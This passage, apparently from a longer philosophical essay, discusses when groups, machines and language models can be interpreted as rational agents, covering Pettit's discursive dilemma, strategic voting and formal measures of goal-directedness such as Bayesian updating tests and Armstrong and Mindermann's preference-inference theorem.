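This works much less well for desires. Hedden says that rationality doesn't require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. It rules out only certain combinations, such as preferring chocolate to vanilla, vanilla to strawberry and strawberry to chocolate. So a man could prefer chocolate today and vanilla tomorrow and be rational on both days. An interpreter who assumed only that he was rational at each moment could expect his beliefs to last, but would have no reason to expect his tastes to last.

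Plans are also a difficulty for Hedden's view. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of someone who wants a bachelor's degree and must choose a subject and stick with it long enough to complete the courses. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. It also explores how someone who shares Hedden's view might do without such a rule.

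### Does an interpreter need stability anyway?

Hedden and Bratman disagree about what a person ought to do, whereas an interpreter needs stability because her evidence comes from past behaviour. Even if the man who changes his favourite flavour every day is doing nothing wrong, she can't use what he ordered yesterday to predict what he will order today. Hedden can accept this, since he grants at the start of his paper that someone whose attitudes fluctuated wildly couldn't do the reasoning and planning needed to achieve his goals.

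To predict what a system will do from what it wanted in the past, an interpreter needs those past desires to affect its later ones. If a woman in New York were copied in Los Angeles, anyone who knew her well could predict what the copy would order for lunch without deciding whether they were the same person, because the copy's tastes come from hers. But an interpreter learns very little from knowing that a man is the same person as yesterday if nothing he wanted yesterday affects what he wants today.

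An observer can predict a system whose desires change if she can find a stable rule behind the changes. A man who discounts hyperbolically may prefer a larger, later reward and then switch to a smaller, earlier one as it gets closer, but his way of discounting stays the same, and she can predict both preferences from it. When she can find no such rule, her problem is like trying to draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, a comparison Dennett uses. He says that in bad enough cases there is no fact about exactly what someone believes and wants, although it is an objective fact that the case is bad.

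How much change an interpreter can handle also depends on how fast she can catch up. Suppose she needs three days to notice that someone's preference has changed. Her account of him will be outdated about 3 per cent of the time if his preferences last a hundred days each, and half the time if they last six. She can shorten the delay by asking him what he wants. A person who announces each change of mind can change it quite often and still be easy to predict, provided that he doesn't change it again before he acts.

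## Groups whose decisions do not fit together

When a group decides by voting, its decisions can become inconsistent even though every member is consistent and nobody has changed their mind. An interpreter can find out how this happened by reading who voted for what, whereas she has to guess what inside a person made his choices conflict.

### A party that votes three times

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that decides its policies by majority vote. In March it promises not to raise taxes if it wins power. In June it promises to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to raise other spending as well. Suppose the party has only three members, who vote like this:

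| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a plan that adds up. A would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, B would pay for more of the other spending by cutting defence, and C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. But if the party took a majority vote on each question, it would choose to spend more on both without raising taxes, which is impossible if it can't borrow.

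An interpreter who treated the party as a rational agent would have wrongly expected it to cut other spending in September, since nothing else fits its first two decisions. She also can't predict what the party will do in office, because it will have to break at least one promise and she can't tell from its decisions which one.

Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if his negligence caused an injury and he had a duty of care. One judge accepts only the first point, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. Each point has a majority, but only the third judge thinks the defendant is liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question or make sure its decisions are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

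We can roughly estimate how often this would happen. Suppose three people vote on whether *p* is true, whether *q* is true and whether both are, and each is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of opinions. They can then vote in 64 equally likely ways. In six of these, about 9 per cent, the majority accepts *p* and *q* separately but denies that both are true. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 per cent, because *p* and *q* each have an even chance of winning a majority but only about a quarter of the members accept both. Members of a real group probably agree more than this, but the more connected questions a group votes on, the more chances it has to contradict itself.

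### How a group can correct itself

Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't tolerate such contradictions for long. Actions based on conflicting judgments can't all serve the same purpose, and a party that kept contradicting itself would become a laughing-stock. The group therefore has to "collectivize reason", which means checking that its decisions are consistent as a whole rather than leaving this to each member.

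The party can let its earlier decisions settle the later ones. It would then skip the September vote, or ignore the result, because its decisions in March and June already require it to cut other spending. Or it can keep the September vote and revoke one of the earlier decisions. Pettit thinks a party may sometimes do this but can't make a habit of it, since nobody could take its commitments seriously if it dropped them whenever they became inconvenient.

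If earlier decisions settle later ones, the order of the votes can determine the outcome. With the same three members, the party could adopt any of their plans:

| Order of questions | Decided by majority | What then has to follow | Whose plan this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, defence, other | No tax rise, more for defence | Cut other spending | A's |
| Taxes, other, defence | No tax rise, more for other spending | Cut defence | B's |
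| Defence, other, taxes | More for both | Raise taxes | C's |

Whoever chooses the order therefore has a lot of power. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* argues that we overlook this sort of control over the agenda when we treat groups as agents. But after the first two votes, an interpreter can predict the third decision without knowing anything about A, B or C.

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a more flexible method called a straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each question as it comes up, then check the result against their earlier votes. They adopt the result provisionally if it fits; otherwise, they work out which votes conflict and discuss which to give up. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve. An interpreter can expect a group that uses this method to remove the contradiction, but needs to know more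 about the group to predict how.

A group that corrects itself can reach a decision that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each condition, so a group that decides by voting on each condition will make the sacrifice.

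The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that a group's beliefs and intentions are only those of all or most of its members. Someone predicting the workers' decision from this idea would ask each of them about the sacrifice, hear three refusals and wrongly conclude that they would reject it. She would do better to treat the company as a single agent that believes the three conditions are met and acts on that belief.

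### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

Majority voting isn't the only rule with this difficulty. In 2002 Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List proved that no rule can meet four conditions at once when the questions are logically connected in ways like those above. The philosopher Lars Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The rule works whatever opinions the members have, provided each member is consistent and has an opinion on every question.
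2. It always gives the group consistent opinions, with an answer to every question.
3. It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
4. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A group that wants to be consistent has to relax at least one of them, and each choice has a drawback. It could relax the second by leaving some questions unanswered. If there are three questions, the group can ensure consistency by requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for any decision. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any one decision, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. But in a party of three, more than two-thirds means everyone, and A, B and C don't all agree about anything, so their party would have no policy on taxes or spending.

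The group could relax the first condition if its members could be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, those in favour were all on one side and those against were all on the other. The majority would then always agree with the member in the middle, who is consistent. A, B and C cannot be arranged this way. List and Pettit doubt that discussion can reliably bring members' opinions into this pattern.

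A group could relax the third condition by letting one member decide everything. The group would then be consistent, but it would lose the benefit of what the other members know, and we could predict it just by interpreting that one member.

List and Pettit prefer to relax the fourth condition, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others, as it does when the group decides by premises. Another method is to choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' votes, but for the party, the plans of A, B and C tie under this method.

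The theorem shows that a group can't always be consistent just by copying its members' opinions one question at a time. It doesn't show that groups must be irrational, because it is about rules for combining opinions.

### What Pettit requires of an agent

Like Dennett, Pettit thinks that whether something is an agent depends on how it functions, whatever it is made of. In 2003 he wrote that an agent must keep its attitudes over time, and must change them and act on them rationally, at least within feasible limits and in favourable conditions. If it finds evidence against one of its beliefs, it must tend to give up that belief. If it believes *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must come to believe *q* or give up one of those two beliefs. If it wants something and believes that an act will bring it about, it must tend to do that act, other things being equal.

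List and Pettit later turned these into three standards. An agent's attitudes must respond to the facts, be consistent with one another and lead to action. A group depends on its members to meet all three, since they gather its evidence, cast its votes and carry out its decisions. Majority voting mainly threatens consistency, but it also interferes with action, because the party can't carry out all three of its policies.

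Pettit admits that such agents are odd. They see and remember only through their members, they have opinions only on matters connected with their purpose, and those opinions are yes-or-no judgments without degrees of confidence. He calls them "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic" persons. But he sees no good reason to deny that they have beliefs and intentions if they function as though they do.

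He also requires a group to be able to pursue its goals in different circumstances. Suppose some strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but we cannot tell from the group what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. We could only work out what helpful people like these would probably think of. A company or a church has procedures for new situations, and these stay in place when its staff change. The requirement is similar to Dennett's demand for ample prediction, since treating the strangers as one agent gives us one good prediction, that they will save the child, and very little else.

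### Moen's objection

Moen argues that groups seldom work in the way List and Pettit describe, because members don't always vote for what they believe. His main example is a committee deciding whether to give a young academic tenure. The members agree that she should get it only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. B and C don't want her to have it, and they care more about this than about what the committee says of her work. They know how the others will vote, so they misrepresent some of their opinions:

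| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes, but votes no | No | No |
| C | No | Yes, but votes no | No |

If the members voted honestly on each premise and the committee based its decision on those votes, she would get tenure, because two members think well of her research and two think well of her teaching. But B and C misrepresent their opinions, so the committee rejects both premises and refuses her tenure. It would also have refused her if the members had voted directly on tenure.

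Suppose instead that B and C care most about the committee's judgments of the candidate's research and teaching. If the committee decides by its premises, they vote honestly and she gets tenure. If it gives priority to the vote on tenure, they vote for tenure against their real opinion so that the committee can accept both premises, and she still gets it. The result depends on what B and C care about and is the same under either rule. Moen concludes that the members control the group's judgments, and that treating the group as an agent that corrects its own reasoning hides this.

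Moen grants that strategic voting leaves the committee's judgments consistent, but an interpreter cannot rely on them to predict what the committee will do next. The committee has gone on record that the candidate is a poor researcher. Suppose the university asks the same committee a month later whether to give her a research prize. The interpreter would predict a refusal based on the record. But A and B think well of her research, and if B no longer has a reason to hide this, she will get the prize.

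Strategic voting can also lead a group to deny what all its members believe. In another of Moen's examples, the members of a party all accept that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party decides whether to support cuts in emissions by voting on three premises: that emissions cause warming, that cuts would not harm the economy, and that cuts would not restrict liberty too much. A accepts all three. B worries only about the economy and C only about liberty. Because B and C both oppose cuts, they vote against all three premises, and the party denies that emissions cause warming. This seems to violate the standard that an agent's beliefs should be responsive to the facts.

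B and C didn't need to deny the science to win the vote. If B had voted honestly about warming and the economy but had joined C in saying that cuts would threaten liberty, the party would have rejected the premise that cuts would not threaten liberty, and would not have had to support them. Wanting to win would give B and C a reason to deny the science only if they were also unsure how others would vote and wanted to be safe. Moen allows for such uncertainty, so the case is possible.

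An interpreter may be able to predict the denial anyway. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, compares the party with a woman who rejects the evidence about warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He argues that the cases differ because there are no agents inside her who misreport what they believe. That difference concerns what produces the denial, and someone who knows that the party dislikes emissions cuts can still foresee its convenient opinion about the science, much as someone who knows what the woman wants can foresee hers.

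The same paper describes a case that counts against its own conclusion. A group of experts divides its work, with one half deciding whether *p* is true and the other deciding whether *p* implies *q*. The first half accepts *p*, the second accepts that *p* implies *q*, and the group concludes *q*. But every member rejects *q*, because each half disagrees with the other's finding. Someone who had read the two findings would easily predict the group's conclusion, though Moen thinks the group's belief may look inexplicable from the intentional stance. Asking the members about *q* would lead to the wrong prediction.

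### Can groups make their members honest?

Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for connected questions like these, any voting rule that nobody can manipulate and that meets some modest conditions makes one member a dictator.

List and Pettit also suggest changing what the members want. If B and C could be persuaded to care about the premises, they would have no reason to lie when the committee decided by premises. Moen answers that their preferences would still determine the result. He accepts that the group would control its own judgments if its members preferred honesty for its own sake. List and Pettit hope that people might come to do so if they admired honest voting and disapproved of dishonest voting. For this to work, the members would have to know one another's real opinions and want one another's approval, and honesty would have to win that approval. Moen thinks honesty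 is unlikely to win approval when most members are pleased with the result of the lie.

Pettit replied in 2023 that group agency was never meant to take power away from the members, who remain in charge. This seems right if we judge agency by the intentional stance. We still count a person as an agent even though his neurons control what he does. But neurons, unlike group members, don't have plans of their own, so Moen is right that a group can go wrong in a way that a person can't.

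Moen predicts the members' votes from what they believe and want, so he is taking the intentional stance toward each of them, although he describes this as taking the physical stance toward the group. Whether it is better to interpret the group as one agent or its members as several depends on what the interpreter knows. A colleague who has talked to B and C can predict the vote on tenure much better by thinking about them. A supplier who wants to know whether a company will renew a contract may not know who sits on its board, and will do better to ask what the company needs and what it has already agreed to. Moen's argument shows that treating a group as one agent is unreliable where members have strong private reasons to bend the group's judgments. It doesn't show that most groups are like this, and his examples are all invented.

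### Rovane on unity and effort

Pettit treats the individual members as the basic agents and the group as something they make. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, considers this position unstable. On her view, a single human being has to achieve rational unity by effort and will, just as a group does, so individual people have no special claim to be the real agents.

Rovane adds that when a group achieves this unity, its members typically can't achieve it across their whole lives, only within parts of them. Suppose A's party adopts C's plan, and A, as its spokesman, defends a tax rise all week but tells his wife at home that it is a mistake. If we treat everything he says as coming from one point of view, he contradicts himself. On Rovane's view, we might assign what he says at work to the party and what he says at home to a smaller agent that occupies only part of his life.

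Pettit disagrees. He holds that it is always the individual who decides whether to act for the group or for himself. People can usually choose to join or leave, and when someone does his duty to the party, others praise him and not just the party. This view also explains A more simply. If he is one man who dislikes the tax rise but wants to be loyal to his party, we can predict what he says both at work and at home. We can also expect him to resign if the party asks too much, which would be hard to explain if the agent at work were only the party.

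Rovane's claim about effort is more convincing than her claim about A. The party in September shows that putting three rational people together doesn't produce a rational group unless somebody notices the conflict and does something about it.

### When decisions belong to one agent

Consistency alone doesn't show that a set of decisions comes from one agent. Pettit points out that an opinion poll might find majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. We would criticise a party for this, but not the population, because nobody expects the population to make its opinions fit together. Even if next month's poll happened to give consistent results, we still wouldn't expect this of the population, and nothing would stop the contradiction from returning the month after.

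A party can also be one agent while its decisions conflict. If its members see in September that their promises don't add up and reopen the vote on taxes, the three decisions belong together, since the later ones affect the earlier ones. An interpreter who wants to know whether a group is one agent should therefore watch what it does after its members notice a conflict.

This test is a little too strict for prediction. A party whose members all think alike may never contradict itself, and an interpreter can treat it as one agent even if it has no way of dealing with contradictions. But this depends on the members continuing to agree. If new members join with different opinions, the interpreter may no longer be able to predict the party's new decisions from its old ones, whereas a party that corrects itself will still have to take its old decisions into account.

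How a group corrects itself also matters. Suppose the party always followed its latest vote and cancelled any earlier decision that conflicted with it. Its policies would always be consistent, but the interpreter could not use its promises from March and June to predict its September decision. She would have to go back to asking A, B and C.

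## Formal tests for treating a system as an agent

Someone interpreting a person or a party has to judge how well its behaviour fits a rational pattern. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace part of that judgment with mathematics. Some ask whether a system fits an interpretation exactly, and others ask how much the interpretation helps to predict what the system does. No definition is generally accepted, and Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found.

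### A machine that updates its beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a system's internal workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It gets signals about this hidden state, and earns rewards that depend on the state and on what it does. A machine counts as solving such a problem if someone can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that two conditions hold:

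1. Whenever a signal moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives for the old belief and that signal.
2. In each internal state, the machine's output is the best act for something with that belief, taking future rewards into account.

Here is a small example. Every minute someone hides a piece of cheese on the left or the right, with equal chances. A detector then signals "left" or "right", and is correct 80 per cent of the time. A robot earns one point for going to the side with the cheese. It has two internal states, P and Q:

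| Internal state | Belief that the cheese is on the left | Output | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | go left | P | Q |
| Q | 20% | go right | P | Q |

After a "left" signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cheese is on the left as

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

After a "right" signal the same calculation gives 0.2. The robot's earlier belief makes no difference, because the cheese has a new hiding place each time. All four transitions therefore lead to the correct belief. In state P, going left earns 0.8 points on average and going right earns 0.2. These averages are reversed in state Q, so the outputs are also correct and the robot passes the test.

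If one transition is changed so that a robot in state Q stays there after a "left" signal, the robot fails the test, even though the other three transitions are correct. Bayes' rule still requires a belief of 80 per cent after that signal, but Q stands for a belief of 20 per cent.

However, the altered robot fails only under this interpretation. It goes left until it first gets a "right" signal, then always goes right. That would be sensible if the cheese started on the left and later moved to the right for good, with the first "right" signal marking the move and any later signals meaning nothing. If P now stands for certainty that the cheese is on the left and Q for certainty that it is on the right, the robot passes.

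A similar trick works for any deterministic machine, meaning one whose current state and latest signal determine its next state. We can imagine a decision problem with a hidden state that always matches the machine's internal state, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in that state. Unless we limit which decision problems an interpreter may imagine, every deterministic machine passes the test.

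Biehl and Virgo deliberately allow imaginary problems because they are testing whether a machine's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct. A robot built for a world of moving cheese would still reason consistently in a world without cheese. They contrast their test with Dennett's approach because the test doesn't depend on whether the interpretation improves anyone's predictions. The test requires full knowledge of the machine's internal dynamics, which Dennett's interpreter doesn't need. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, so it doesn't cover machines that only approximate Bayes' rule.

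### Doorstops and detectives

A follow-up paper, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), defines a belief as a set of possibilities that the system has not ruled out, which is simpler than using probabilities. It deals with systems that keep something within limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees.

Virgo and colleagues start with all the combinations of system state and surroundings that an observer counts as good. From these, the observer picks a set that the system and its surroundings never leave once they enter it. When the system is in a given internal state, she attributes to it the belief that its surroundings are in one of the conditions paired with that state in the set. Because the system and its surroundings stay in the set, the system's beliefs stay true as its state changes. They also change as a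 reasonable person's would, if we allow the person to forget things. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret a system in this way exactly when the system, given a suitable start, can stay within the good combinations.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues say we needn't take this belief seriously, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

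They also stress how much the observer has to choose, including where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the observer's choices, and says this probably holds for any reasonable definition of agency. Dennett also lets the interpreter choose a stance, but these theorems don't measure how well each choice works.

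### As-if agents

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system responds to what it senses, not its internal workings. The responses may be partly random. They ask when a system behaves as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it is one. To interpret a system, an observer describes an imaginary environment in which an event called success may or may not happen at each step. This description covers both what the system believes about the world and what it wants. The observer may attribute these beliefs and wants to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to bring about success at least once in that environment.

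Every system has an interpretation of this kind, because we can choose a goal that nothing the system does can affect, and then any behaviour is optimal. A stricter test requires a goal that only the system's actual behaviour serves best. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a goal exists for all deterministic systems and no others. A system that acts at random is mixing several definite ways of behaving, and at least one of these must do as well as the mixture. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. But a goal constructed this way explains little about the system's behaviour, as does attributing to a lectern a wish to stay where it is.

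They also ask whether an interpretation can last, which matters to anyone relying on past evidence about a system. If an interpretation fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not yet happened.

For example, suppose a man in London wants a friend in York to get at least one letter from him. His first letter, which has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, asks her to move to Leeds at once. He can send one more letter, but can't find out whether the first arrived. He should address the second to York, because it matters only if the first was lost, and in that case she is still there. Under the updated interpretation, he therefore believes she is in York, although she is probably in Leeds.

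An interpreter may find this odd, since the man would surely bet on Leeds. McGregor and colleagues show that she can always avoid the oddity by choosing another interpretation. Here, she can interpret him as believing that his friend is probably in Leeds but caring only about the first letter to arrive. His beliefs then follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule.

A system with limited memory can behave as well as its memory allows even though no interpretation of its behaviour updates in the required way. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a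 coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated interpretation implies that he should certainly turn off at the next, but he tosses the coin again.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to determine which of the many permissible interpretations are better, or for which systems the intentional stance is more productive than the physical stance.

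### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare how well two descriptions of a system predict its behaviour. A device description says what the system does in response to each input, and an agent description says what goal it pursues. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

Three of Dennett's examples can each be described as a device or as an agent. Physics predicts a falling stone's path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead, the device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description is just that it wants to win at Go.

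Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the whole path. Lower is better, and a difference of one multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

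| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, at odds of nearly a hundred thousand to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle was very unlikely to wander there by accident. The random triangle counts as a device with 92 per cent probability, but this is misleading because the test only compares the two descriptions and doesn't measure whether either is good. Guessing among the four directions with equal chances would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description.

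Another triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. If an agent can have only one goal, this path scores 92.1 for an agent and 64.5 for a device, so the triangle looks like a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change goals, with a probability that falls over time. The agent score dropped to 30.3, so the triangle looked like an agent again. As with the records of 64 choices, a single change adds little to the description.

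The result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how simply her language describes each. An observer who ignored computing time could turn any agent description into a device description by adding a general planning program to it. The program adds a fixed length to the description, which hardly matters over a long enough record. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest counting the time a description takes to run as well as its length. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate agents from other things even in principle, since every deterministic system is perfectly suited to some goal. This objection does not apply to the grid experiment, which allows only four goals, none of them made to fit a particular path.

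### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the choice between agent and device, and measure how much a supposed goal improves predictions over random guessing. Their example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese, and chooses the level of competence that best predicts its moves. Here the best prediction is that it will go to the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability she gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a fifty-fifty guess:

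0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero. A score of 0.19 is about 0.28 bits, the same amount that bar code with 20 per cent noise would save per dot in Dennett's frames.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

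If the goal is unknown, an observer can test a family of goals and keep the one that scores highest. The family must exclude goals that concern only the system's own actions, because any deterministic system would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude them by considering only goals about outcomes, such as where a mouse ends up.

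An experiment on a small grid shows why the choice of goal matters. The experimenters enlarged the target from a single square to as many as four squares along each of two edges. The score for the official goal fell as the target grew, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best goal in the family stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and so its behavior seemed aimed only at those.

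Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse going after a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would settle for eating the cheese tomorrow. They also imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. If two mice compete for the same piece, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

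The maze without cheese is not much of a problem if we treat the score as evidence, since a mouse's behaviour there can't show whether it wants cheese. The other cases show that the score depends on which situations the observer includes. She can often separate two goals by arranging a situation in which they lead to different acts, such as by offering the mouse a different food, but only if she has thought of both goals. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their method requires being able to arrange such situations, and that a system's score can change when its circumstances do.

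A low score may also come from lack of ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still miss it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a system's performance with the best its abilities would allow. A score of one means the system made full use of its abilities, and zero means it did no better than chance.

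### The same behaviour from opposite desires

A high score for wanting cheese doesn't by itself show that a mouse wants it, since an incompetent mouse that hated cheese might behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this observation into a theorem. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad.

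Take the man under the tree, and suppose that he shelters whenever it rains and walks on whenever it is dry. At least three pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the act with the highest reward | One point for sheltering in rain or walking on when it is dry |
| Chooses the act with the lowest reward | Minus one point for the same acts |
| Ignores rewards, shelters in rain and walks on when it is dry | None |

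Further observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the man would do in every situation. We might still hope that the correct pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that produces the man's behaviour, whatever it is.
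2. Applying its planner to its reward gives a complete description of his behaviour, so this description needs hardly any more program than the pair does.
3. A few more instructions turn a description of his behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table.
4. Each of the three is therefore almost as short as the simplest pair, and simplicity can't rule it out.

A shorter argument shows that opposite desires can explain the same behaviour. Given any planner and reward, we can reverse the reward and have the planner reverse whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out and take only a few symbols to describe. So if a sensible account says that the man wants to stay dry, another that is about as simple says that he wants to get wet but consistently acts against that desire.

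The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair had a very short name. The simplicity principle still fails if it counts running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the three odd ones, because it must specify exactly how strong each human bias is. They don't prove this, but they argue for it by pointing out, for example, that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when someone explains the alternative.

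To get an answer, the observer has to add assumptions that she can't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. She could assume that the man is perfectly rational. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can then identify a goal in principle, if she can observe everything and design the situations herself. She could instead assume that he makes random errors, but fewer when more is at stake. That excludes the planner that always chooses the worst act, but she will misread people whose errors are systematic. Owain Evans and colleagues assumed particular kinds of bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred people's biases and preferences together.

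Looking inside a person may also help to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice matching Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that he will win. These opposite desires lead to the same act. If we could read her program and found that she had calculated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour, and this is much harder to tell in a brain.

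The theorem does limited damage to Dennett's method. All the pairs give the same predictions of what the man will do, so an interpreter who only wants to predict him loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. But the wrong choice could lead someone who wants to help him to take away his umbrella. Dennett's method also includes the assumptions that the theorem shows are necessary. Its assumption of rationality excludes a planner that always does the worst thing, and its list of basic desires counts against a wish to get soaked. The method doesn't settle how much of a person's odd behaviour to attribute to odd desires and how much to bad reasoning, which is what Stich and Dennett disagreed about.

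### Exact fit and predictive gain

The cheese-seeking robot shows how differently the two kinds of test treat mistakes. Suppose that a third version works like the original, except that once in a hundred times it ends up in the wrong internal state. The table gives each version's result on Biehl and Virgo's test, and its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of finding the cheese:

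| Robot | Exact fit with the original interpretation | Exact fit with some other interpretation | Predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 0.69 |
| Wrong state once in a hundred | no | only trivial ones | 0.64 |
| Stays in Q for good | no | yes | 0 once in Q |

The original robot gets the highest possible score, although it finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time, because it always does the best thing given the signal. The robot that slips once in a hundred times is nearly as predictable, but it fails the exact test, which requires every state that might follow a signal to stand for the correct belief. Since either state might follow any signal, P and Q would have to stand for the same belief. The robot acts differently in the two states, which makes sense only if both directions are equally good. The robot that stays in Q ignores the detector, so assuming that it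 has the goal of finding the cheese doesn't help predict what it does, but it fits the story about moving cheese perfectly.

An exact test is useful to someone who has designed a machine and wants to know what its internal states could mean. A predictive test is much better for deciding whether to take the intentional stance, because it tolerates the slips that real agents make and shows how much they reduce predictive accuracy. The result still depends on the baseline. MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing, which almost any regularity can beat, whereas an interpreter wants to know whether some other method would predict as well with less effort. Orseau and colleagues come closer to testing this by using a rival description as the baseline, and closest when they also count the time each description takes to run.

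## Language models as a test case

A language model is a network of numbers trained on a vast amount of text to predict how text continues. To write a reply, the network calculates how likely each possible next word is, a program picks one of the likelier words partly at random, and the process repeats. Further training makes the replies read like those of a helpful assistant. Researchers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. They can't do this with a person, so language models offer an unusually good chance to measure how much behaviour an interpreter can predict by attributing beliefs and desires.

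### The network, the conversation and the character

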